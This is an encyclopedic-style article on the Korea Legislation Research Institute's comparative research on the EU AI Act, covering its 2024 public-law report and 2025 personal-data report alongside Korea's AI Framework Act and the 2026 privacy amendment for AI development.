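# The Korea Legislation Research Institute's comparative studies of the EU AI Act

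## KLRI and the two laws it compares

The Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI) is a state-funded institute in South Korea that studies legislation and advises the government on it. Since 2024 it has published research on the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It has also surveyed AI regulation in the United States, China, Japan and Singapore. South Korea passed its own general AI law, the AI Framework Act (also called the AI Basic Act), in December 2024, and KLRI studies foreign statutes to find out which of their solutions would suit Korean law. Its two main publications on the subject are a December 2024 report on public law and a December 2025 report on personal data in AI development.

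### What KLRI does

The institute opened on 30 July 1990 under a special statute of December 1989. According to KLRI's *Introduction*, the President of the Republic contributed its founding property, and a former Minister of Legislation was the first chair of its board. Since 2005 it has belonged to a national council of research institutes under the Prime Minister's Office. In the *President’s Message*, Han Young-soo calls KLRI the country's only government-funded research institute that specialises in legislation. It also takes on projects for ministries and public institutions, so the government is both its funder and a client. This matters when KLRI recommends a balance between promoting AI and restraining it, because the government has an interest in both.

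KLRI says it produces about 300 research reports a year. KOSSDA, a social science data archive at Seoul National University, gives a similar figure and describes a recurring survey of Koreans' views on law as the institute's main study. The two AI reports, 295 and 241 pages long, are a small part of this output. KLRI has published an English summary of each report's topics and main proposals.

The institute's list of functions begins with research on Korean and foreign law. Foreign law matters partly because ministries, as well as members of the National Assembly, may propose bills. A ministry drafting a law on a new technology has no Korean precedent for its definitions or duties, but it can borrow them from abroad. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), Sangchul Park finds that the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) modelled Korea's AI Framework Act on the EU AI Act,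 with lighter obligations. Park is a law professor at Seoul National University who has long argued for amending the Korean Act. Its central term, "high-impact AI", came from a Canadian bill that expired in January 2025 without becoming law. KLRI studies how foreign provisions work in their home countries, which helps ministries borrow from them more successfully.

KLRI did not write the AI Framework Act, though. According to Park, the MSIT gave the drafting to one of its own agencies, the National Information Society Agency. The ministry later divided the work on guidelines for business compliance among four other bodies. Any influence KLRI has comes through advice, expert meetings, and a third product, its translations, which foreign readers are more likely to have used.

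KLRI translates Korean statutes into English, a task it took over from the Ministry of Government Legislation. At first, KLRI charged for online access. The Korea Times' *English Translation of Korean Law Available Free* (2010) reported the end of the charge in April 2010, when the site held nearly 1,000 texts. By October 2026, KLRI's *Recently Translated* listed 3,259 entries. Each text goes through ten steps, including four rounds of correction and separate checks by a terminology committee and a native speaker. KLRI's *번역공정* ("translation process") puts the usual wait at about six months from the day a statute takes effect. KLRI warns that its translations are for reference only and have no legal force.

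The AI Framework Act is among these texts, and its English wording is not settled. KLRI (2025) translated the Act as first promulgated. Two KLRI editions of the version amended in January 2026 use different English terms. The bilingual edition (KLRI, 2026) uses "learning data" in Article 15 and "domestic agent" in Article 36, while the English-only edition (KLRI, 2026) uses "training data" and "domestic representative". Both translate the same Korean law, so a difference between two English quotations of the Act may not reflect a difference in the law.

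Other translators follow KLRI's conventions. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University explains in a note to its translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), that it took "framework act" from KLRI's translation guidelines. A more literal translation of the Korean would be "basic act", which is why the law has two names in English. Park also cites KLRI's database when he sets out the Act's articles on high-impact AI.

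### The AI Legislation Team and the November 2024 forum

KLRI set up an AI Legislation Team in 2024. KLRI (2025) says the team responds to a need for "comprehensive legal system revision" that would promote AI development and use while minimising risks and side effects. The staff chart in KLRI's *Organization* lists the team under the Department of Future Legislation and the Global Law Survey Team under the Department of International Cooperation. Lee Yoo-bong led the AI Legislation Team in 2024, and Jung Won-jun had taken over by April 2025.

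Much of its early work was comparative. On 19 August 2024 it brought researchers and officials together in Sejong to discuss which public bodies should govern AI. According to KLRI (2024), Lee Jae-hoon, a law professor at Hankuk University of Foreign Studies, explained how the EU enforces its Act and what the European Commission and its AI Office do. Ra Ki-won, a KLRI researcher, covered the United States and the United Kingdom and concluded that Korea needed a central organisation responsible for AI safety, along with institutions for safety research. The AI Framework Act, passed four months later, provides for an AI Safety Institute in Article 12. The meeting may not have influenced this provision, since governments in several countries were founding such institutes at the time and Korea had co-hosted an international summit on AI safety in May 2024.

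The same month, KLRI and the Korean Public Law Association held a two-day conference on how public law should respond to AI. The subjects included fundamental rights, data privacy, taxation and energy law (KLRI, 2024), and the institute's public-law report at the end of the year also covers all four.

The larger event came on 12 November 2024, when KLRI and the Ministry of Government Legislation held a forum titled "AI and Future Legislation" for about 150 experts from Korea and abroad. Juha Heikkilä, the European Commission's adviser on AI, gave the keynote on the structure and main features of the EU AI Act, the EU's support for AI research, and its efforts to lead AI legislation internationally. KLRI (2024) listed Anders Rasmussen, deputy secretary-general of the European Parliament, among the participants, and Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser at the Parliament, among the presenters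 of the first session. That session covered AI legislation in major jurisdictions, including the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom. The other presenters were Elif Kiesow Cortez of Stanford University, Jordan Richard Schoenherr of Schreiner University, Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute and Choi Kyung-jin of Gachon University.

Korean officials heard about the EU Act from people who worked for the institutions that had made it. Those people were better placed to explain the law than to criticise it, and in any case most of its duties did not yet apply.

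The second session was about the use of AI. Dorota Lost-Sieminska of the International Maritime Organization described its work on AI rules, and Lee Yoo-bong spoke on legislation for workplaces that people share with AI. Han, KLRI's president, said that the world was at a turning point in AI legislation and that the institute would use the discussions to help "lay the legal foundation for the stable development of AI technology".

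After Korea passed its own law, the team began studying the Korean rules as well as foreign statutes. At a conference in April 2025, Jung argued that AI's unpredictability makes it hard to verify how a result came about, and that without minimal legal rules for development, controlling AI's use might become even harder. In September 2025 he gave an overview of the Act's draft subordinate rules at a seminar that KLRI held with the law firm Kim & Chang and the Korean Association for Information Law. Asia Business Daily's *Kim & Chang to Host Seminar on Subordinate Legislation* listed panelists including the MSIT's director-general for AI policy and managers from Google Korea and Naver, the Korean search company. KLRI's research therefore has a fairly direct route to the ministry and the companies that the law binds.

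### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI by risk, so the more harm a use of AI could do, the heavier the legal duties. It has four levels of risk, and it bans practices at the top level. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a data protection think tank, compares the two laws in FPF (2025) and lists among the banned practices social scoring, the untargeted scraping of internet or CCTV images to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The next level is high-risk AI, which companies may sell and use only under strict conditions. It includes safety components of products that EU law already regulates, and systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education and law enforcement. The third level carries transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine. The remaining uses pose minimal risk, and the Act imposes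 very few duties on them. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products, with extra duties for developers of models that pose "systemic risk". The Act entered into force in August 2024 but applies in stages, from February 2025 to August 2028.

### The AI Framework Act

Korea put promotion and regulation into a single statute. In KLRI's translation, the chapter on developing AI technology and fostering the industry has seventeen articles, on matters such as training data, data centres, start-ups and support for small firms. The chapter on ethics and trustworthiness has ten, and only six of those, Articles 31 to 36, contain the main duties of businesses. These duties depend on the kind of AI. High-impact AI means systems that may significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights and that operate in one of ten fields named in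 the Act, from energy supply and drinking water to hiring, loans and the assessment of school pupils. The government can add other fields by decree. Generative AI produces text, sound, images or other output by imitating the structure and characteristics of its input data, as FPF's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* explains. Very large AI systems come under a separate safety article if the computation used to train them reaches a threshold. The enforcement decree, the presidential decree that fills in what the statute leaves open, sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and adds two conditions, on how advanced the system is and how much harm it could do.

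The two laws share some vocabulary, which makes comparing them both easier and riskier. Both define an AI system as one that infers outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, with varying degrees of autonomy and adaptability. The EU's "high-risk" and Korea's "high-impact" are also similar categories, but their boundaries differ. The Korean bills used "high-risk" until a National Assembly committee replaced it with "high-impact" in November 2024. The laws also use different terms for the companies they regulate. EU law distinguishes the provider, who develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it professionally. Korean law calls these companies "AI business operators" and divides them into those who develop and provide AI and those who offer products or services using AI that others have developed. Many readers took the second group to be equivalent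 to the EU's deployers, until the MSIT interpreted the term differently in its guidelines.

### The order of events

KLRI's main publications and the two laws overlapped in time as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force |
| 12 November 2024 | KLRI and the Ministry of Government Legislation hold their forum |
| 26 November 2024 | A National Assembly committee merges nineteen AI bills into one |
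| 26 December 2024 | The National Assembly passes the AI Framework Act |
| 31 December 2024 | KLRI issues its public-law report |
| 21 January 2025 | The government promulgates the AI Framework Act |
| 31 December 2025 | KLRI issues its personal-data report; the National Assembly amends the AI Framework Act |
| 22 January 2026 | The AI Framework Act enters into force |
| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes an amendment to the EU AI Act |

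The forum took place two weeks before the committee settled on a single bill, early enough for its arguments to reach the people working on the text. KLRI's reports came later. *Tasks of Public Law in Responding to Social Changes* (2024), which examines the design of the EU AI Act within a wide survey of public law, is dated five days after the final vote. That was too late to affect the statute as passed, but the enforcement decree, the guidelines and any amendments could still change. An amendment later enlarged the national AI committee, defined training data and created a legal basis for AI research institutes, according to *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper. The National Assembly passed it on the same date that appears on KLRI's *Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing* (2025), a study of when developers may lawfully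 train AI on personal data.

Korea legislated after the EU, but Park calls its AI Framework Act the world's first fully implemented general AI law, because almost all of it took effect while the EU was still phasing in its own Act. He qualifies "fully implemented" by noting that the MSIT has suspended fines for the first year and investigates only serious cases, such as loss of life or human rights abuses.

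The EU has since changed the law that KLRI was studying. Companies originally had to comply with most of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. But the bodies that write the technical standards missed their August 2025 deadline, and the European Commission argued that companies needed more time. The amendment of July 2026, known as the AI Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive fields and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes it as a targeted change that left the Act's core obligations alone. From 2 December 2026, the amendment also prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Both KLRI reports predate the amendment, so they present the original EU AI Act to Korean lawmakers.

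## The 2024 report on public law and AI

KLRI's *Tasks of Public Law in Responding to Social Changes in the AI Era* (2024) examines how Korean public law should change as AI spreads through government and daily life. Public law governs relations between the state and the people under its authority, so it covers constitutional rights, administrative decisions, policing and taxation. The report discusses legal foundations, then AI legislation in Korea and abroad, then problems in five areas: public order, community safety, data, energy and asset management. This account relies on KLRI's English summary, which lists the topics and proposals but gives few of the reasons for them.

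Article 20 of Korea's General Act on Public Administration allows a fully automated system, including one that uses AI, to issue an administrative decision if another statute provides for it and the decision involves no discretion. KLRI examines the first use of this power, the automatic approval of registrations for imported food. The main difficulty is determining which decisions involve no discretion. On food safety, KLRI argues that the law must weigh efficiency and safety together, without giving either priority.

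### KLRI's earlier work on AI law

The institute was asking similar questions before the EU proposed its Act. In an October 2018 report for KLRI, Jang (2018) observed that Korean law concentrated on developing and spreading AI, and that the country had not begun to seriously discuss the social and economic effects. Jang also complained that other countries were removing unnecessary rules to win markets while Korea responded poorly. Both concerns appear again in the 2024 report.

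This work included European law by May 2023, when KLRI and the Korea Association of Artificial Intelligence and Law held a conference on generative AI. The programme, *Legal policy challenges and countermeasures in the era of generative AI* (2023), includes talks by Alberto De Franceschi of the University of Ferrara on EU regulatory trends and Giusella Finocchiaro of the University of Bologna on Italy's blocking of ChatGPT. Officials from the MSIT and Korea's privacy regulator presented their plans in the second session.

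KLRI ran two other projects alongside the public-law report. *AI 활용과 대응을 위한 입법분야 조사 연구* ("a survey of legislation for using and responding to AI") is a 227-page study from October 2024 (Ra, Lee and Yoon, 2024). In the other project, Lee Yoo-bong studied legislation for AI impact assessments, and KLRI included that work in its presentation of the year's main results (KLRI, 2025).

### The EU AI Act and delegated acts

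The 2024 report introduces the EU AI Act's definition and classification of AI, its scope, its risk-based structure and its use of delegated acts. The Act defines AI by its ability to infer, which separates it from software that only follows rules written by people. A Korean article from June 2024, *유럽연합 인공지능법(AI Act) 최종안의 주요 내용과 입법적 시사점* ("main contents of the final EU AI Act and lessons for legislation"), explains that the Act can apply to providers outside the EU if they have users inside it, and that it exempts military and national security systems and pure scientific research. *유럽연합 인공지능법(EU AI Act)의 주요내용 및 시사점* (2024), from the Korean software policy institute SPRi, notes that the Act also places duties on importers and distributors. A Korean company that sells AI in the EU therefore has to comply with the Act whatever Korean law requires.

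A delegated act is a rule by which the European Commission supplements or amends parts of an EU law without going through the full legislative process again. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission may supplement or amend only "non-essential" elements, and the law itself must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. The law can also let the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, withdraw the power or block a particular act.

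The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses this procedure for the parts most likely to become outdated. Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to the list of high-risk AI if they fall within one of the eight fields already listed and pose at least as much risk as the uses already there. Article 51 lets the Commission change the amount of training computation, initially 10<sup>25</sup> operations, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk. These powers last for five years from August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either body can also block an individual act within three months, extendable to six.

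Delegation matters because AI can change faster than a legislature can amend the law. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force more than three years later. OpenAI released ChatGPT in between, and the legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. If the computation threshold could change only through the same legislative process, it might be obsolete before each revision took effect.

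The drawback is that officials, not elected members, write rules with large consequences. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) regard the Act as a shift from reactive to proactive governance, but see open questions about its democratic legitimacy and whether it can keep up with the technology. Article 290 limits the legitimacy problem by reserving essential choices for the legislature. For example, the Commission cannot add a prohibited practice by delegated act, so the ban on AI that generates intimate images without consent needed the full amendment of July 2026. Korea's nearest equivalent to a delegated act is the enforcement decree, over which the National Assembly has no comparable veto.

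### Three foreign models

KLRI compares a centralised model in Europe, a sector-by-sector model in the United States, and a Chinese model in which the state both controls AI and actively supports it. The summary names the EU AI Act but no American or Chinese law, so the American and Chinese measures cited below are not KLRI's examples.

Europe's model centralises rules more than enforcement. Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the Act as product safety legislation "at heart", which treats AI systems as products that must meet common requirements before they circulate in a single market. Member states may add their own restrictions only where the Act expressly authorises them. National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

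The United States had no general federal AI law when KLRI was writing. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 illustrates the American approach, since it told federal departments to deal with AI in their own fields, such as health and employment. It also imposed a more general duty on developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. States also passed their own laws. The Korean law firm Hwawoo (2024) counted seventeen states with AI legislation by May 2024.

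President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, three weeks after the date on KLRI's report. In *AI 기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향* ("the direction between innovation and regulation under the AI Basic Act"), 전 (Jeon, 2025) treats the revocation as part of a policy of deregulation. Agencies kept the powers that older statutes gave them, so the Food and Drug Administration could still review AI in medical devices. A sector-by-sector system can thus survive a change of government, but whatever an executive order adds to it is easy to remove, a weakness Korea avoids by using a statute.

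China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services came into force on 15 August 2023 and were the country's first rules specifically for generative AI, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Kawashima (川島, 2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* ("the balance between regulation and innovation in China's generative AI rules"), traces how they changed. The internet regulator's draft of April 2023 emphasised control and covered everything from development to the finished service. Three months later, seven government bodies, including the ministries for industry and for public security, issued a final version much more favourable to innovation. It does not cover AI that a company develops but does not offer to the public. It still requires generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion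 must undergo a security assessment.

China also regulates one technology or problem at a time, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls a "small-incision" approach. China has not enacted a general AI law, although the international law firm HSF Kramer reports that representatives from the National People's Congress proposed one in June 2025.

In this respect China resembles the United States more than Europe, and other scholars have classified countries differently from KLRI. Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, divides countries into two groups. The EU, Canada and Brazil take a "horizontal" approach, with uniform rules for AI in general, while the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Switzerland and "potentially" China make rules for particular contexts. Park sorts countries by the form of their rules, whereas KLRI sorts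 Europe and the United States by form but China by how much the state intervenes, so KLRI does not apply one criterion to all three of its models. A country could adopt a single law with light duties or many narrow laws with severe ones, and KLRI's labels would not help a Korean legislator choose between them.

### Options for Korea

The report sets out several ways to regulate. Soft regulation uses guidelines and other measures without legal force. Under self-regulation, companies set and apply their own standards. After-the-fact regulation applies only once a product has caused harm, through compensation or penalties. These approaches can be combined. For example, a company might follow voluntary standards and still have to pay damages when its system injures someone. KLRI places foreign approaches on a range from strong regulation under a single AI law to frameworks that leave more to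 the industry.

A second set of options concerns how the law classifies AI. KLRI finds that some approaches regulate it as a tool, some as a combination of tools and infrastructure, and some as infrastructure for society. The summary does not define these terms, but the practical differences are fairly clear. If AI is a tool, the law can concentrate on its uses, for example by applying employment law to a program that screens job applicants. A law that also covers infrastructure must deal with the data, computing centres and underlying models on which many tools depend. Treating AI as social infrastructure, like electricity or telephone networks, raises questions of access and reliable supply.

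Some of KLRI's proposals fit this last view best, because they would not follow from rules on individual AI products. KLRI considers whether private companies should have legal duties to reduce the digital divide, and it calls for more binding energy planning, a larger electricity supply and more offshore wind power.

KLRI then proposes a redesigned framework to promote technological growth and national competitiveness while guarding against misuse that violates constitutional values. The report focuses on the rights to equality, control over one's personal information, and freedom of expression, which it discusses in connection with deepfakes and American law on social media. It also says that regulators should consider the many layers of an AI system.

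This is a weak case for choosing one model over another, because the EU, the US and China all claim to combine growth with protection. The EU AI Act lists support for innovation among its purposes, Biden's order covered both the development and the safety of AI, and China's measures give development and security equal weight. In its summary, KLRI does not say which regulator should take charge, which duties should bind companies or what would happen to companies that broke them. Nor does it explain which features of Korea's economy or constitution favour a particular design. KLRI may argue these points in the full report, but the summary only describes the range of models and does not show why one of them suits Korea.

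The National Research Council for Economics, Humanities and Social Sciences (경제・인문사회연구회, 2024), the state research council to which KLRI belongs, went further and argued that Korea should regulate AI industry by industry because the problems differ. In finance, it wanted transparent, explainable algorithms and safeguards against risks to the whole financial system. In manufacturing, it gave priority to sharing data between companies and building the infrastructure to store and process it. The argument is open to dispute because some harms, such as discrimination, occur in many industries, but it connects facts about the Korean economy to a form of regulation.

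Korea chose a single law anyway. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* ("the Korean AI Basic Act and its limits in social security"), Yang Seung-yeop (2025) describes it as a mixture of a European type that stresses basic rights and an American type that promotes industry, with somewhat more weight on promoting industry. KLRI had proposed a similar balance.

### Police use of AI

KLRI's proposals for particular areas of law are more specific. For instance, it proposes rules on who may obtain the information that self-driving cars collect. It would also remove the reference to human "thoughts and emotions" from the Copyright Act's definition of a work, which currently excludes what a machine makes alone.

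KLRI analyses a decision on policing by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. This is probably the judgment of 16 February 2023 on the police laws of Hesse and Hamburg, though the summary does not identify it. Hesse's police used software from the American company Palantir to search separate databases and link their data. The court held that both states' provisions violated the right to informational self-determination, a person's right to decide how others use information about them.

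The court reasoned that connecting data interferes with this right even when the police collected each item lawfully, because the combination can reveal things that no single database did, including about people with no link to a crime. How serious the interference is depends on the amount and kind of data and on the method of analysis. The court saw particular dangers in self-learning systems, whose results may be discriminatory or hard for officials to trace. For the most intrusive analysis, it required a sufficiently specific danger to especially important interests, such as life or liberty. The two laws allowed analysis well before such a danger arose and set hardly any limits on data or method. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and let Hesse's continue, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023 at the latest.

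KLRI also lists what AI could do for the Korean police, such as analysing types of crime and the tools criminals use, following movements on CCTV, and mapping crime with GeoPros, a geographic profiling system. The German test would treat these uses very differently, because tracking someone from camera to camera can reveal far more about that person than a map of past burglaries. The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction. It bans predictions that a person will commit a crime if they rest on profiling alone, but this ban does not cover maps of crime by location. It also tightly restricts live facial recognition by police in public places. KLRI's summary lists the police uses as possibilities without distinguishing them in this way.

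The German approach depends on the legislature to write the limits into statute. Korean civil society groups doubt that Korea's legislature has done so. According to APC, an international digital rights network, the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet and the Institute for Digital Rights studied AI in law enforcement and other public services and concluded that the AI Framework Act largely leaves out key regulations.

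### Generative AI and personal data

KLRI proposes expanding the definition of "personal data processors" in the Personal Information Protection Act, Korea's general privacy law, to include operators of generative AI. Despite the English translation, the Korean term is closer to the EU's "controller", which decides why and how to use the data and carries the main legal responsibility, than to the EU's "processor", which handles data on someone else's behalf.

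KLRI says the amendment is meant to protect people's rights over their data. It might help because the Korean law applies to those who process personal information to operate "personal information files", meaning collections arranged so that the information is easy to search. A model trained on text from the internet may be able to reproduce someone's address, but it is not a searchable file in the ordinary sense. An explicit definition would stop the company that trained it from arguing that the law does not apply.

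The change might matter less in practice than it appears to, because Korea's privacy regulator was already treating AI development as part of its job. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2025 Comparisons* (2025), the regulator issued a guideline on personal information in AI development in July 2024 and a model for managing AI privacy risks that December. Still, a definition in the statute would bind companies and courts more firmly than guidance does.

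"Operator" also needs a careful definition, because KLRI's summary does not distinguish companies that develop a model from those that only use one. A developer can choose its training data and retrain its model, but a shop that puts another company's chatbot on its website cannot. If both had the same duty to delete a customer's information, the shop could not meet it for data inside the model.

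The report's other proposals on data are to clarify what counts as personal data, define profiling and its legal basis, and create exceptions. The exceptions could loosen the law for some of the companies that the wider definition would bring under it. KLRI returned to that problem in *Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing in AI* (2025).

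## The 2025 report on personal data in AI development

KLRI's December 2025 report begins by noting that AI developers say their greatest difficulty in using personal data is that "the lawful basis other than consent is unclear". This account relies on KLRI's English summary, which gives the main findings for each country but little supporting detail.

Under Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, a company that collected personal information by consent or to perform a contract needs new consent, or another legal ground, to use it for something else. Asking for consent again is slow and expensive when the records concern millions of former customers. The company can instead anonymise the data, so that nobody can identify the people in it. It can also pseudonymise the data, replacing names and other identifiers so that identification requires extra information. But according to *National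 Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, the original form and context of video, audio, images and text often affect how well a model performs. For example, blurring faces in street footage may hide glances that show which way a pedestrian is about to walk.

The July 2024 guide from Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), allows developers to train on publicly available personal information if their legitimate interests clearly outweigh the rights of the people concerned. It does not cover companies that want to reuse their own customers' private records. A second guide, from August 2025, recommends that developers of generative AI check where their data came from, remove or disguise sensitive details, and filter the model's inputs and outputs.

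KLRI also sees a risk of conflict between regulators. The MSIT administers the AI Framework Act and the PIPC enforces privacy law, so both could claim authority over the same training data. KLRI proposes joint guidelines and supervision, and a clear rule that privacy law takes priority wherever personal data is involved.

### Data protection and sandboxes in the EU

Article 2(7) of the EU AI Act keeps EU rules on personal data, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force. A company that fully complies with the Act therefore still needs a lawful basis under the GDPR for the personal data in its training set.

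Besides consent, the possible grounds in Article 6(1) of the GDPR include the "legitimate interests" of the company or a third party, unless the interests and rights of the people concerned outweigh them. KLRI objects that this ground does not make clear whether a particular use is legal. The company weighs the interests itself, and it may learn only after training the model that a regulator or court disagrees. Any balancing test has this problem, including the one in the Korean bills that KLRI also discusses, but under those bills the regulator would decide before training began.

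Article 59 of the EU AI Act gives companies a more definite permission to reuse personal data that they lawfully collected for another purpose. The permission applies inside an AI regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which a company can develop or test a system under special rules. The company may use the data only to develop, train and test a specific AI system. As adopted in 2024, the article also requires the system to serve a substantial public interest in a listed field, such as health, energy, transport or public services.

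KLRI considers this exception too narrow for general-purpose AI. The company must keep confirming that the data was originally collected lawfully, which KLRI thinks makes it practically impossible to develop a general-purpose system in a sandbox. Such systems learn from vast amounts of data from many sources, and nobody could check how every item was collected. The objection is much weaker for a hospital building one diagnostic tool from its own patient records, since the hospital knows how it obtained them.

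Article 60 covers a later stage. It allows a company that provides high-risk AI, or intends to, to test it in real-world conditions outside a sandbox before putting it on the market. The company must follow a testing plan, and it can work alone or with the organisation that will use the system. This shows a developer how a finished system behaves, but it does not solve the problem of finding lawful training data.

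Some member states have had their own sandboxes. France was running them before the EU AI Act entered into force, and their expert advice was mainly about GDPR compliance. Germany was still preparing its legal framework when KLRI wrote the report.

Korea's sandboxes go further than advice by temporarily lifting specific legal requirements. Companies have used them to work with original voice and video recordings, for example to prevent phone scams and develop self-driving robots. 권 (Kwon, 2026), in *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야* ("AI should advance while verifying safety"), describes a system for treating severely injured patients that the MSIT admitted to a sandbox in May 2026. Because many patients arrive unconscious, the system records video in trauma rooms without prior consent, provided the operators obtain consent afterwards and remove identifying details. Kwon, a patent attorney, points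 out that patients, pedestrians and people on the other end of a phone call never applied to join the experiment. In the EU, companies in a sandbox remain liable for harm to such third parties, and Kwon says liability for damages also remains in Korea.

These exemptions last two to four years, according to PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026). The regulator argues there that exemptions under laws for promoting industry do not protect privacy well enough. It wanted a permanent rule in the privacy law.

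### The United States, Japan and Singapore

KLRI finds that the United States offers few lessons for Korean legislation. Federal law does little to regulate AI or privacy, and the states that have passed privacy laws treat privacy as a consumer protection issue. American law does not clearly define how far developers may use personal data, and KLRI sees no strong movement to change that.

The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has acted in individual cases. When companies broke a federal law on children's online privacy, it ordered them to delete the children's data and stop using it to improve their products. These orders may be more useful to Korea than KLRI's verdict suggests, because a Korean regulator will also have to decide what to do when a company has already trained a model on data it had no right to use.

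Japan passed a general AI law in May 2025. FPF's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes it as a law to encourage AI, with no penalties and only one direct obligation for businesses, to "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures. KLRI notes that the act had no special rule on personal data in AI development, so developers had to follow the ordinary privacy law. Japan's privacy regulator was considering whether to relax some parts of that law and tighten others.

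KLRI's account of Japan is out of date on the point that matters most to developers. The Japanese government settled on an amendment to its privacy law soon after the report, and the Diet passed it on 10 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026). The bill allowed companies to give personal data to third parties without consent if the recipients used it solely for compiling statistics or similar work. One Asia Lawyers' *Overview and Key Points of the Cabinet Decision on Amendments* (2026) explains that this includes AI development of a statistical kind. The regulator must still specify the conditions, and the law is due to take effect by July 2028 (MLex's *Japan's PPC outlines plans for implementing amended privacy law* (2026)).

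Singapore interested KLRI more. It has no general AI law, and its Personal Data Protection Act normally requires consent. But the Act also lists exceptions, two of which can cover AI development:

- **Business improvement.** A company may use personal data to develop AI that improves its existing products or services. KLRI thinks this exception could apply very broadly.
- **Research.** This covers AI systems for the public interest. It can still reach many companies, because a system with a public purpose may also be commercial.

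Neither exception applies if anonymised or pseudonymised data would be enough, or if the use might infringe people's rights. The company also needs safeguards suited to the amount and sensitivity of the data and the number of people who can see it. Singapore's regulators have published guidelines on how to apply these rules.

KLRI says the exceptions have "great implications" for Korea. They show that a law based on consent can allow commercial AI development without a sandbox. They also depend on companies judging their own cases honestly, at least until a regulator investigates, a risk the Korean bills avoided.

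### The Korean bills

Two members of the National Assembly proposed adding a special rule for AI to the Personal Information Protection Act. The law firm Shin & Kim dates the first bill, by Min Byung-deok of the Democratic Party, to 31 January 2025, and the second, by Koh Dong-jin of the People Power Party, to 13 March. Both bills would let a company reuse original personal data, with names and faces intact, to develop or improve AI. The company would need approval from the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) instead of further consent from the people concerned. Koh's bill would also allow a shorter review if the PIPC had already approved an identical or similar project.

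KLRI describes three substantive conditions, all of which the company would have to meet:

1. Developing the AI would be difficult with anonymised or pseudonymised data.
2. The company has strong safeguards, such as a secure space for processing the data.
3. The purpose includes promoting the public interest or a social interest, and the risk of unjustly harming anyone's interests is very low.

One of KLRI's objections is that the exception might be too wide. KLRI asks whether Korea needs a second system for original data when developers can already train on pseudonymised data, and whether a broad exception could make the rest of the privacy law ineffective. It also doubts that anyone can judge "public interest" and "social interest" concretely.

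Another objection is that companies could hardly use the rule. KLRI believes that most would find it very difficult to satisfy the first condition. It also reports a concern that the public-interest requirement would make the rule much less useful, and argues that a profit motive should not disqualify a project with wider social benefits. Companies might also hesitate to apply because the PIPC would publish the content of its reviews, which could expose their AI plans.

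These two sets of objections are compatible, since a vague condition can be too strict in one case and too lenient in another, but they make the PIPC's judgement very important. KLRI therefore wants more reviewers with expertise in particular fields and an organisation to supervise projects after approval. It also calls for technical protections such as federated learning, which trains a model where the data is stored instead of gathering the data in one place, and differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide any one person's contribution.

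A third bill, from Kim Tae-nyeon, would amend a different law to encourage trade in AI training data, with standard contracts and quality certification. On this bill, KLRI mainly asks for a single definition of "AI training data" across Korea's AI, data and privacy laws.

KLRI concludes that Korea needs an alternative to what it calls a "rigid legality framework centered on prior consent". It says personal data should be seen as a community asset as well as something that belongs to an individual, and that the special rule must come with detailed safeguards so that people's rights do not become meaningless.

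The case for the change relies heavily on national competitiveness. KLRI's summary doesn't estimate how much worse Korean models perform with pseudonymised data, or how many projects companies have abandoned for lack of data. Treating data as a community asset also leaves open who should benefit, since the company that trains the model keeps the profits. The public-interest condition is therefore hard to give up, even if it is as vague as KLRI thinks.

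### The amendment of 2026

A National Assembly committee merged Min's and Koh's bills on 14 May 2026. Civic groups made a last attempt to stop the merged bill in August (Jenny Lee, 2026, *South Korea's AI personal-data carve-out faces pushback ahead of expected passage*), but the Assembly passed it on 20 August. 장 (Jang, 2026) reports in *AI 개인정보 특례 내년 3월 시행* ("special rule on AI and personal data takes effect next March") that the government promulgated it on 8 September and that it takes effect on 9 March 2027.

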